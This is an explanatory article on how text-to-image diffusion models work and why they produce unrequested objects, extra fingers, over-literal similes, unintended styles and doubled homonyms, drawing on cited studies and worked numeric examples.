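# Hallucination, over-literal rendering and unintended styles in text-to-image models: the cases, their causes and the limits of attribution

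## How a text-to-image model turns words into a picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until an image is left. When OpenAI released its Images 2.6 update in November 2026, users were making about 4 billion images a week with the company's products, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

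The pictures usually resemble what the user described, but some contain an object nobody asked for, show a figure of speech as a physical thing, or come in a style not named in the prompt. To explain such a picture, one has to know which of the several stages of generation could have introduced the unwanted part.

### One prompt, stage by stage

In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" and got a picture with a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, show how such a sentence becomes a picture.

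A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt gives about eight. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector carries some information about other words in the sentence, so the vector for "tiger" can differ between a simile and a sentence about a zoo.

Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran it on a compressed version of the image. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other, the decoder, turns the latent back into an image. In FLUX.2-klein, a recent open model that *ImageTTS* (2026) describes and reuses for speech, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with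 32 numbers in each cell, a sixth as many numbers as the pixels hold. Generation starts from a latent of random numbers, or noise. A different random seed gives different numbers, and so a different picture for the same prompt.

The backbone, today usually a transformer, takes in this noisy latent, a number for how noisy it is, and the text encoder's vectors, and estimates the noise. Removing part of that noise gives a slightly cleaner latent, which goes back into the backbone. Each round is one denoising step. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) used 30 steps for each of the five open models it tested, while the fast model FLUX.1-schnell needed only four in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026). After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. It normally receives no text, so the words have no further effect.

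How the backbone learns its job matters for everything that goes wrong later. Engineers take the latent $z_0$ of a captioned image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $z_t$, and train the network to recover the noise. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right],$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the backbone's estimate, $t$ the noise level, $y$ the caption and $\tau$ the text encoder. Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards data instead of the noise. Neither objective has a term for whether a picture obeys a sentence. Both reward good guesses about images given the captions that came with them, and if photographs captioned with "tiger" nearly always show a tiger, then a tiger is a good guess.

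Different aspects of the picture also become predictable at different times. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 steps and trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the backbone's internal activity partway through. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good at step 6 as at step 21, while answers about colours, textures and clothing improved a good deal between those steps. High accuracy at step 6 shows that the information was already there, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was absent, since the reading method may have missed it.

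### A small attention calculation

The words act on the latent through attention. In the original design each patch of the latent produces a query vector, and each token produces a key vector and a value vector. The match between a query and a key sets how much of that token's value goes into the patch:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

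This example uses one patch near the middle of the canvas, three tokens and invented numbers. The query and key vectors are four numbers long, so each dot product is divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

| Token | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Weight if the dot product for "tiger" were 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| fierce | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
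| tiger | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The first set of weights gives the patch mostly information from "coach", while the second gives it as much from "tiger" as from "coach", which makes a man with a striped face a plausible outcome. The formula has no separate way to handle things that the prompt mentions but doesn't request. For "as fierce as" to keep the tiger out of the picture, the vectors must already contain that instruction, or a later computation must supply it.

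Real models repeat this many times. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks, each with its own attention, so 30 denoising steps mean 1,710 rounds of attention for one image. Each round runs in several parallel copies. At 512 × 512, the model works with 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, most of which are padding when the prompt is short. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use joint attention, which puts image patches and text tokens into one list, so patches draw on each other as well as on the words, and the text vectors change as the image develops. A patch can therefore get information about a tiger from the patch beside it, even in a round where it gives the word "tiger" almost no weight.

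### Guidance

Attention alone tends to give pictures that follow the prompt loosely. Most diffusion systems therefore add guidance (in full, classifier-free guidance). At each denoising step the backbone runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

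If one number in the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a guidance scale $s$ of 4.5, the setting Wang and colleagues used, gives 0.20 + 4.5 × 0.10 = 0.65. Some models, including FLUX.1-dev, take the scale as an extra input and need only one run. Either way, guidance strengthens the influence of the whole prompt. It cannot strengthen the coach without also strengthening the tiger, so a high scale could plausibly make an unwanted association more visible.

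### What the text encoders learned

The vectors come from a text encoder. For years the standard one was half of CLIP, which also has an image encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained at OpenAI on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each training batch held 32,768 image-text pairs. Training pushed the vectors of each true pair towards the same direction and pushed apart the vectors of all the wrong pairings, about 1.07 billion per batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

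The team had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption and found it slow. Matching whole captions to images was easier, but it probably requires the model to learn less about grammar. A batch will seldom contain both a photograph of a tiger and a photograph of a coach as fierce as a tiger, so a rough list of the things a caption names is often enough to find the right image.

CLIP is also used to score how well a generated image matches its prompt. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, multiplied by a constant. The constant varies between papers, so Huang and colleagues report scores around 0.7 and Wang and colleagues report scores around 30. The score is likely to be unreliable when a prompt mentions something that should not be shown, because a visible tiger is likely to bring an image closer to a sentence containing "tiger".

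Google trained T5, another text encoder, on text alone, by removing stretches of a passage and having the network restore them. T5 handles long sentences better than CLIP, but its only information about how things look comes from what people write. Many recent generators use a full language model as the encoder. FLUX.2-klein takes its vectors from Qwen3, which stays frozen (unchanged) while the backbone trains. Among the models Wang and colleagues compared, Dreamlike Photoreal uses CLIP, PixArt uses T5, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large use both, and Qwen-Image uses a language model.

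Where to look for causes depends on the encoder. CLIP may have linked a word to a typical look before the generator's training began. With a text-only encoder, the backbone has to learn that look from captioned images. FLUX.1 complicates the search because it uses both kinds of encoder. T5 supplies the token vectors, while CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which directly adjusts the backbone's blocks. A style introduced through the CLIP vector would not belong to any particular word.

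### Rewriting, and systems that draw inside a language model

In many commercial products, a language model first expands or rephrases the user's prompt, and the image generator receives only the rewritten version. This step, called prompt rewriting, is usually added because people write short, vague requests. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open system with such a rewriter, gives the example of a user who asks to "add a title" without saying what the title should be.

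OpenAI illustrates prompt revision with a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The original wording leaves open which animal wears the scarf, but the revised prompt puts it on the otter. It also describes both animals as "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style," a style the user had not requested. If the picture then came out sugary, the first place to look for the cause would be the revised prompt, not the image generator.

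Users cannot always turn off prompt rewriting or see the rewritten prompt. Microsoft states that customers using OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud could not turn rewriting off, although they could read the result. Ideogram also returns its rewritten prompt. OpenAI's developer tool shows the chat model's revision, but Huang and colleagues list GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana among the generators that do not reveal their internal rewriting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a newer "thinking" mode in which the system can also search the web and reason about a basic prompt before it produces the final image.

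Some systems have no separate diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive and built into the chat model, unlike the diffusion-based DALL·E. An autoregressive model produces one token after another, each conditioned on those before it. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) explains how this extends to images through a visual tokeniser, which turns them into tokens from the same vocabulary as the text, and a single transformer, which learns to continue mixed sequences of both. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) lists hybrid designs that write text token by token but produce images by diffusion, either within the same transformer or in an attached decoder.

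These designs still turn words into vectors and use attention, so the same kinds of failure can occur in them. But a purely autoregressive model has no denoising steps to inspect, and outsiders cannot inspect the internals of closed products. Researchers have therefore done most of the detailed causal work on open diffusion models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the most widely used systems.

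### Three failures, and one that is different

A hallucination is content in the image that the prompt does not ask for, such as a sixth finger on a hand holding a cup. (Some researchers use the word only for images unlike anything in the training distribution.) Applying this definition takes some common sense, because every picture contains details the user left open. When Yamamoto and colleagues prompted for "capital letter a", they got a dark green letter. Few people would object to the green, since the letter had to have some colour, but a second letter floating beside it would count as a hallucination.

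Over-literal rendering means drawing something that the user mentions in the prompt but does not ask to see, such as the tiger on the coach's banner. Wang and colleagues, who call this failure literalization bias, give the example of a man eating bread "as hard as stone", with an actual stone in the picture. The stone is the simile's vehicle, the thing to which the subject is compared. Huang and colleagues use the broader term over-realization, which also covers things the prompt negates or describes as imagined or hidden from view. Strictly speaking, the tiger is also a hallucination, since nobody asked for it, but here an investigator can start from the word "tiger" in the prompt.

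An unintended stylistic association occurs when a word, character or language in the prompt gives the image a style the user did not request. For instance, a prompt written in Japanese for a house by a lake might produce a woodblock print. This failure is harder to count than an extra object because the only sign of it may be a palette or a manner of drawing.

Omission is the opposite of over-literal rendering. If the otter has no scarf, the model has left out something the user requested, and the remedy is to strengthen a word's influence rather than weaken it. Standard evaluations have mostly looked for omissions, and Huang and colleagues point out that these tests count everything the prompt mentions as required. A picture of the coach with no tiger therefore loses marks, even though it shows exactly what the sentence describes.

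### What an explanation can be about

Suppose the model draws the coach with a tiger's head. The word "tiger" is the obvious candidate for the cause, but "fierce" could have contributed too. In T5, every token takes in information from the tokens on both sides, so the vector at "fierce" may also carry some of the meaning of "tiger". One can test such a guess by changing the prompt and generating again from the same seed.

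Researchers may instead explain the head by identifying which components of the system produced it: the rewriter, the text encoder, or certain layers of the backbone at certain denoising steps. They usually test such an explanation by intervention, changing an internal quantity during generation and checking whether the image changes as predicted. Mazur and colleagues, for example, scale up or down the activity of single features, which are directions in the network's activations that respond to one recognisable concept.

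It may also identify which training images led the model to draw a tiger there. Photographs of sports teams with tiger mascots are a reasonable guess for the banner, but a less reasonable one for the head. Retraining the model without those images would test the guess directly, but retraining a large generator is far too expensive to do for one picture.

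## Objects and body parts that nobody asked for

Unlike the tiger on the coach's banner, other unrequested content corresponds to no word in the prompt. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) give the example of the prompt "a horse", which might consistently produce a horse with a rider. They count all such unrequested content as hallucination and divide it into objects, attributes and relations. The rider is a hallucinated object, a wedding cake that always comes out white and tiered has hallucinated attributes, and a man and a dog who always appear joined by a leash have a hallucinated relation. These examples are illustrations from a short position paper that reports no measurements.

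Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, use the word for images that the real data would practically never contain. If $q(x)$ is the probability density of the real data at image $x$, their hallucination set is

$$H_\epsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. Suppose a model trains only on photographs of five-fingered hands and draws one with six fingers. That image belongs to $H$. The ridden horse does not, because photographs of ridden horses are common. Kasaei and Rohban's definition covers both pictures, but the rider and the sixth finger probably have different causes.

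### What a prompt leaves open

Kasaei and Rohban write the requested objects as a set $O$ and count any object in the image outside that set as a hallucination. Taken literally, this rule covers even objects that the prompt implies. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example of a monkey cutting a cake, who needs something to cut with. Similarly, an image of a man counting money in a car has to show a particular currency and put the steering wheel on one side or the other. Few users would complain about the unrequested knife, and many would complain if it were missing. An unrequested rider on a horse is harder to excuse, and a saddle or a fence falls somewhere in between.

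A rider in one picture of "a horse" is a fair reading of the prompt, but a rider in 95 pictures out of 100 shows a tendency of the model. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) looked for such tendencies in the attributes of 100 everyday concepts. The team wrote six prompts for each concept that left its attributes open, generated 100 images per prompt with each of 12 models, and had GPT-4o answer questions about the images, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" Some prompts put the concept in an odd place, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, to test whether the usual attributes would persist. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. The team called an answer a default behaviour if it accounted for at least 80% of the images, and between 39% and 56% of the concept–attribute pairs had one, depending on the model.

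Rassin and colleagues trace these defaults to captions. People rarely write "yellow banana", so images captioned just "banana" usually show a yellow one, and the model learns to make bananas yellow by default. The team searched LAION, the public web dataset used to train the early Stable Diffusion models, for captions that mention a concept without the attribute. They compared the photographs attached to those captions with the images three Stable Diffusion versions generated from them. The frequencies of attribute values in the photographs and the generated images correlated at 0.73 to 0.88. With new prompts from outside the dataset, the correlation was still 0.61 to 0.72.

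This is decent evidence that a model fills gaps in a prompt with whatever usually accompanied the prompt's words in training. But the evidence is correlational and comes from older models. It also concerns attributes, so extending it to whole objects such as riders is a modest extrapolation.

### Between the peaks

A sixth finger needs another explanation if no training image had one. Aithal and colleagues propose mode interpolation. Modes are regions where real data is concentrated, and the model interpolates when it produces something between two of them, where there is no data.

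Their simplest experiment replaces images with single numbers. A third of the data clusters around 1, a third around 2 and a third around 3, each cluster following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\mu \in \{1,2,3\}} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

At $x = 1$ the density is about 2.66. At $x = 1.5$, ten standard deviations from the nearest peak, it is about $10^{-21}$. The team counted a value as hallucinated if it lay more than six standard deviations from the nearest peak, so between the first two peaks this covers values from 1.3 to 1.7. On average, 100 million draws from the true distribution would include about 0.2 values that far out, so probably none. The team trained a diffusion model on 50,000 draws and used it to generate 100 million numbers, some of which fell between the peaks.

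The score is the slope of the logarithm of the density. It gives the direction and strength of the push that moves a noisy sample towards likely values. A diffusion model learns it indirectly by estimating the noise, which is the score multiplied by a negative number that depends on the noise level. Near a peak at $\mu$, the score is roughly $(\mu - x)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is 0.0025. A sample just below 1.5 therefore gets a strong push down towards 1, and a sample just above it gets an equally strong push up towards 2. The table compares the true score at the end of denoising, when hardly any noise is left, with the estimate from a hypothetical network that can only produce a straight line between 1.4 and 1.6.

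| $x$ | True score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | −160 | −160 |
| 1.45 | −180 | −80 |
| 1.48 | −192 | −32 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.52 | +192 | +32 |
| 1.60 | +160 | +160 |

A sample at 1.48 should get a push of 192 towards the first peak, but the smoothed network supplies only a sixth of that. Early in the process this hardly matters, because heavy noise blurs the three peaks into one broad peak whose slope is easy to learn. In the last steps the true score has a near-vertical jump, and a network that has learned a gentler version leaves some samples in the gap when the process ends.

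Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score against the true one and found this smoothing in roughly the last 20 of 1,000 steps. When they ran the sampler with the true score instead of the learned one, the in-between values disappeared. This intervention supports the smoothing explanation much more strongly than the plots alone would. The team also got fewer stray samples when they used more training data or more sampling steps, or moved two peaks further apart. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters on a square grid, the stray samples lay between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals.

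Smoothing may not be necessary. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, proved that samples can get stuck between modes even with the exact score. They compared two ways of running the same trained model. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM adds none and can therefore skip steps. Because of the zero in the middle of the table, a sample very close to the midpoint gets almost no push, and without fresh noise it may leave too slowly to reach a peak in time. DDPM's noise tends to knock it off the midpoint. In their experiments, DDIM hallucinated more than DDPM at every step count they tried, so skipped steps do not explain the gap, and using a few DDPM steps at the end reduced it. This is consistent with the substitution test if Aithal and colleagues used a sampler that adds noise, as seems likely.

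Other researchers have tried to correct the score itself. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the curvature of the log density to sharpen the score between modes. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) relates the leak to how fast the score can change from one point to the next. It reports fewer hallucinations on synthetic and real datasets after making the score steeper.

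### Shapes, hands and a detector

Extending this finding from numbers to images is less certain. Aithal and colleagues built a dataset of 5,000 small black-and-white images, each with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half, so no image contained the same shape twice. The model trained on them repeated a shape in about 5% of the images it generated.

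Averaging two training pictures pixel by pixel would produce two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. So the interpolation can't have happened in pixel space, although the team formally defines it there. The team argues that it happened in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of activity at the network's narrowest layer, the two-square images lie between images with one square near the top and images with one near the bottom. But t-SNE plots can distort distances, so this is much weaker evidence than the substitution test.

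For hands, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a dataset of 190 people opening and closing their fingers against a white background. It produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. People had often blamed bad hands on training photographs in which the hand is small or partly hidden. The photographs in this experiment had neither problem, so neither is necessary for the failure, although both could make it worse in a general-purpose model. The experiment does not show where the modes are or that the bad hands lie between them. The researchers call mode interpolation a potential hypothesis for extra fingers in large generators.

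Their detector relies on the fact that every denoising step $t$ implies a guess $g_t$ at the finished image. For a sound sample the guess settles down, while for a sample between modes it keeps changing. The detector takes a chosen range of $n$ steps, works out the average guess $m$, and measures how far the single guesses stray from it:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} (g_t - m)^2$$

A sample with a high $V$ is flagged as a hallucination.

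| Data | Hallucinations removed | Sound samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers around three peaks | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

With shapes, where about 50 images in 1,000 are bad, these rates would remove 47 or 48 bad images and about as many good ones. The hands figure comes from 128 images that the team labelled by eye, of which 40 showed the wrong number of fingers. The range of steps also has to suit the data. It was the last 15 steps for the single numbers, but steps 850 to 700 out of 1,000 for the shapes, long before the end.

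### Prompted generators

Most of these models take no prompt, whereas a text-to-image system conditions on one, works in a compressed latent space and usually applies guidance. Any of these differences could change the results.

The definition is hard to apply to text-to-image models. Nobody can compute $q(x)$ for natural images, so in practice people inspect the images by eye, for example by counting fingers. Users also often want something that no photograph shows. If someone asks for a snail made of glass playing chess, a perfect image might well fall inside $H$. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) similarly notes that some interpolations combine attributes the user wants and are not hallucinations. Two papers on video generation nevertheless build on the idea. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) reuses the variance detector, and *Risk Decomposition for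 Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies the definition to the latents of prompted video models.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a prompted image generator. The researchers regard mode interpolation as a partial explanation and offer a complementary one based on local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the model could vary an image slightly. A hand can properly vary in pose and skin tone, but on their account a hallucinated hand can also vary in spurious ways, such as in its number of fingers. On 128 generated hands, local intrinsic dimension separated good from bad better than the variance detector did, even when the detector used its best range of steps. A correction that lowers the dimension during the last part of sampling cut the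 share of malformed hands from 29.3% to 9.0%.

The team then tried the correction on Stable Diffusion XL, which takes prompts. They searched for a prompt that gave realistic hands with clear errors, and three people judged 64 images. The share with errors fell from 77.1% to 53.1%. Because the team picked the prompt for its failures, 77.1% doesn't measure how often the model gets hands wrong in general. More importantly, no single setting worked across different images, though the researchers could tune the correction for each one. They guess that in such varied data, a bad hand against a plain wall might have the same dimension as a good hand in front of patterned wallpaper.

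Something related to the small-model account probably operates in prompted generators too, but the evidence comes from one prompt on a 2023 model, and over half the images still had errors. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* lists a systematic understanding of hallucination in natural images as an open problem, along with reliable ways to measure it.

Errors from the two causes should also respond differently to more data and to rewording the prompt. More data of the same kind reduced interpolation, but it would leave the proportion of ridden horses about the same, and a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly would still draw the rider. Rewording should help with the rider, since captions about wild horses accompany different photographs, but it's less clear why it would remove a sixth finger. A single picture can involve both causes. If "a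 horse" produces a rider with three legs, co-occurrence explains the rider well but the third leg poorly.

### Benchmarks that ask questions

Researchers who measure hallucination at scale mostly use the word in another sense. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) divides hallucinations into faithfulness errors, where the image conflicts with the prompt, and factuality errors, where it conflicts with what is known about the world.

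Faithfulness tests take their questions from the prompt. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) turns the image into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes and relations, and a language model answers the questions from that list. In *InfiHall-Bench*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as content that contradicts or omits an explicit requirement. They found that older benchmarks barely separated newer models, with three versions of the generator Infinity scoring between 0.513 and 0.524 on one test of complex prompts. Their own 411 prompts combine about four requirements each, such as a colour, a position and an action, and a multimodal model grades each one from 0 to 10.

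None of this detects a rider that the prompt didn't ask for. If the prompt is "a horse", a picture of a person riding a horse still passes every question based on the prompt, even if the scene graph lists a person.

Factuality tests come closer to detecting unrequested additions, because their questions go beyond the prompt. Lim, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, took 200 prompts from science and history textbooks. For each prompt, GPT-4o examined a factual image, usually the textbook's own figure, and a faulty one from DALL·E 3, and explained why the first was right and the second wrong. It then used these explanations to write five multiple-choice questions per prompt, which people checked. For a prompt requesting ancient comb-pattern pottery, DALL·E 3 added small circles and other decorations that the real pot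 lacks, which a question about the pattern can catch. The method still finds only the additions that someone anticipated, and it needs a subject with a correct answer, which a generic prompt such as "a horse" doesn't have.

The score is the fraction of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly from the image. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) later ran the same benchmark on newer generators.

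| Images | Science | History |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.353 | 0.535 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.728 | 0.667 |
| GPT-Image | 0.818 | 0.796 |
| Gemini-Image | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| Factual images | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The factual images score below 1, which Lim and colleagues attribute to noise in the questions or mistakes by GPT-4o. The best 2025 generators scored nearly as high as the factual images in science, and Gemini-Image reached 0.854 when a retrieval system first looked up facts and pictures on the web. However, these averages give partial credit. When Lim and colleagues required all five answers to be right, DALL·E 3 passed on 23% of the science prompts and the factual images on only 52%. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with human scores, but that check covered only ten images.

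## One ambiguous word drawn as two things

OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in 2022, often turned the prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" into a scene with both a flying mammal and a wooden bat. Both objects correspond to the word "bat", whereas the unrequested rider on the horse corresponded to no word in its prompt. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, called this homonym duplication (a homonym is a word with unrelated senses). They argue that people don't read language this way. "A flying bat" can mean an animal or a stick, but a reader who has settled on one meaning doesn't also apply the other to the same word.

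### How context brings out both senses

DALL·E 2 has a default sense for most homonyms. For "fan", it tends to draw the cooling device. To get both senses, Rassin and colleagues usually added context that suggested the less common one without excluding the default. In "A fan at a hot sports event", the event suggests a supporter but the heat still suits a cooling fan, and all 12 images showed both. Specifying the sense in the prompt mostly prevented duplication. For example, "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

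The paper reports 17 such prompts, with 12 images for each, and duplication in 80.3% of 216 images. But 17 × 12 is 204. The paper's counts for each prompt add up to 164 duplicated images, which is 80.4% of 204 but only 75.9% of 216. So the percentage is sound, and 216, which is 18 × 12, is probably a slip. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke the failure, so the rate is little guide to how often it happens in everyday use.

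They also found prompts in which a single word shaped two things at once. For each prompt, they wrote a control version with just enough changed to remove the suspected influence.

| Prompt | Unrequested result | Images with it | Control prompt | Images with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish and a gold ingot | Golden fish | 12 of 12 | A fish and an ingot | 0 of 12 |
| A basket ball near groceries | Groceries in a basket | 12 of 12 | A football near groceries | 5 of 12 |
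| A seal is opening a letter | Sealed letter | 10 of 12 | A large water mammal is opening a letter | 1 of 12 |
| A zebra and a street | Zebra crossing | 10 of 12 | A zebra and a gravel street | 0 of 12 |

In six pairs of prompts, a descriptive word such as "gold" affected a second object in 97.2% of images, compared with about 15% for the controls. In ten pairs, something else in the image took on a property of an object such as the zebra in 92.5% of images, compared with about 7% for the controls. The controls matter most for the groceries, because groceries often come in a basket anyway.

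In one case, the ambiguous word was not in the prompt. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, while "a bird and a construction site" did not. Rassin and colleagues infer that the model first maps the description to a concept and then draws from the concept. They could not tell whether the text encoder or the image generator was responsible, because OpenAI had not released the model's internals.

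### A word's vector as a sum of its senses

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed that the encoder gives "bat" a vector that is roughly the sum of an animal vector and a baseball vector. A translation system might hold the same mixture, but it has to output one French word and so drops the other sense. A diffusion model has no such constraint, so both senses can influence every denoising step and appear in the picture.

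A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the sum of two sense vectors can represent both senses. Let the animal sense be (1, 0) and the baseball sense (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1.

| Vector | Coordinates | Cosine with animal | Cosine with baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sense | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Baseball sense | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
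| Sum edited towards the animal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |

The sum is closer to each sense than the senses are to each other. Even if the two senses were at right angles, their sum would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, whereas an unrelated word in a space of several hundred dimensions would typically have a cosine near zero. The last row comes from an edit like the one White and Cotterell used. It removes the word's whole component in the plane of the two senses, then adds back the animal vector minus any part that points towards baseball.

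They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion, which also uses CLIP and which duplicated homonyms for some prompts. In one experiment they encoded two separate prompts, such as "cat" and "tree", averaged the encodings and generated 30 images from the result. Across the reported pairs, 41.5% of images showed both things, 55.2% showed only one and 3.3% showed neither. They had selected pairs known to work, so the experiment shows that a sum can produce two objects but doesn't measure how often it does. "Cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead, which the researchers attributed to similar concepts sharing the same part of the vector space.

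For the edit, they wrote sets of matching sentences, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They estimated a direction for each sense from the differences between the vectors for "bat" in these sentences. Editing a word's vector along these directions shifted the images towards the chosen sense, and this worked for words including "bass", "crane" and "seal".

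This is good evidence that the directions control which sense appears, but weaker evidence that the unedited vector is a sum. White and Cotterell point out that the vector can be split into a part lying in the plane of the two senses and a remainder, but this is true of any vector and any plane. They also found that vectors from ambiguous sentences usually had negative dot products with both sense directions, whereas a simple sum would give positive ones. The directions are rough estimates from a few handwritten sentences, so this result doesn't refute the idea of a sum, but the real geometry is probably more complicated than the table shows.

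The experiments also don't settle what happened in DALL·E 2. That model uses the same type of encoder, but it has an extra network that predicts a CLIP *image* vector from the text and passes it to the generator. The second sense could survive or disappear in that network. White and Cotterell expected their findings to carry over because DALL·E 2 is larger and has more room to keep unlikely senses. The difference in size would also explain why Rassin and colleagues saw less duplication in smaller models, although Rassin and colleagues suspected that those models followed prompts less well.

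### Newer models and prompt expansion

In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured duplication on a much larger scale. They gave 171 homonyms, each as a one-word prompt, to 11 open diffusion models, including versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They generated 50 images per word with each model, 94,050 in total, and crowd workers marked which senses they saw in each image. About 5% of the images showed more than one sense. The rate did not correlate with model size, which is weak evidence against the idea that larger models duplicate more because they have more capacity.

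The 80% and 5% figures are not directly comparable, because most of the DALL·E 2 prompts contained context designed to bring out both senses. The word "date" allows a fairer comparison, since both teams used it alone. DALL·E 2 drew two senses in 7 of 12 images (58%), and the newer models did so in 6.9%. That looks like a real improvement for this word, but it doesn't show how the newer models would handle a prompt whose context suits both senses, such as a fan at a hot sports event.

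The rate also varies widely between words. Both senses of "bank" appeared in 0.5% of images, compared with 59.5% for "heel" and 57.4% for "diamond". Some of the high rates probably do not reflect confusion, since a gemstone can have a diamond-shaped outline and a high-heeled shoe may have a foot in it. The crowd workers failed to agree on about one image in ten.

Kaskov and colleagues then had a language model expand each word into a prompt of a sentence or two, turning "bass" into a fish leaping from a lake at sunrise. On PixArt-Alpha, the one model they tried this with, duplication fell very slightly according to people, from 5.54% to 5.03%, and from 9.58% to 5.66% according to an automatic judge. They asked the language model for the best prompt containing the word but did not mention ambiguity, and after expansion 84% of the images for "cape" still showed two senses. An expansion can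 also choose a sense the user did not intend.

Expansion helped much more when translation had created the ambiguity. The Russian word for a romantic meeting is not a homonym, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit. The team tested 37 such word senses by translating them into English for the model Playground 2.5. Without expansion, half the images showed a sense the user had not meant. When the language model expanded the prompt in Russian, where the word's meaning was still clear, and the result was then translated, that share fell to 22% and duplication fell from 16.5% to 8.9%.

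### Testing the encoder's output directly

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) studied a closely related error, in which a model draws the wrong sense of an ambiguous word even though the sentence makes the right one plain. For "bats fly around a baseball stadium", for instance, the model draws baseball bats. The team extended the list from Rassin and colleagues and kept 110 prompts that people found unambiguous and that had produced images of the wrong sense.

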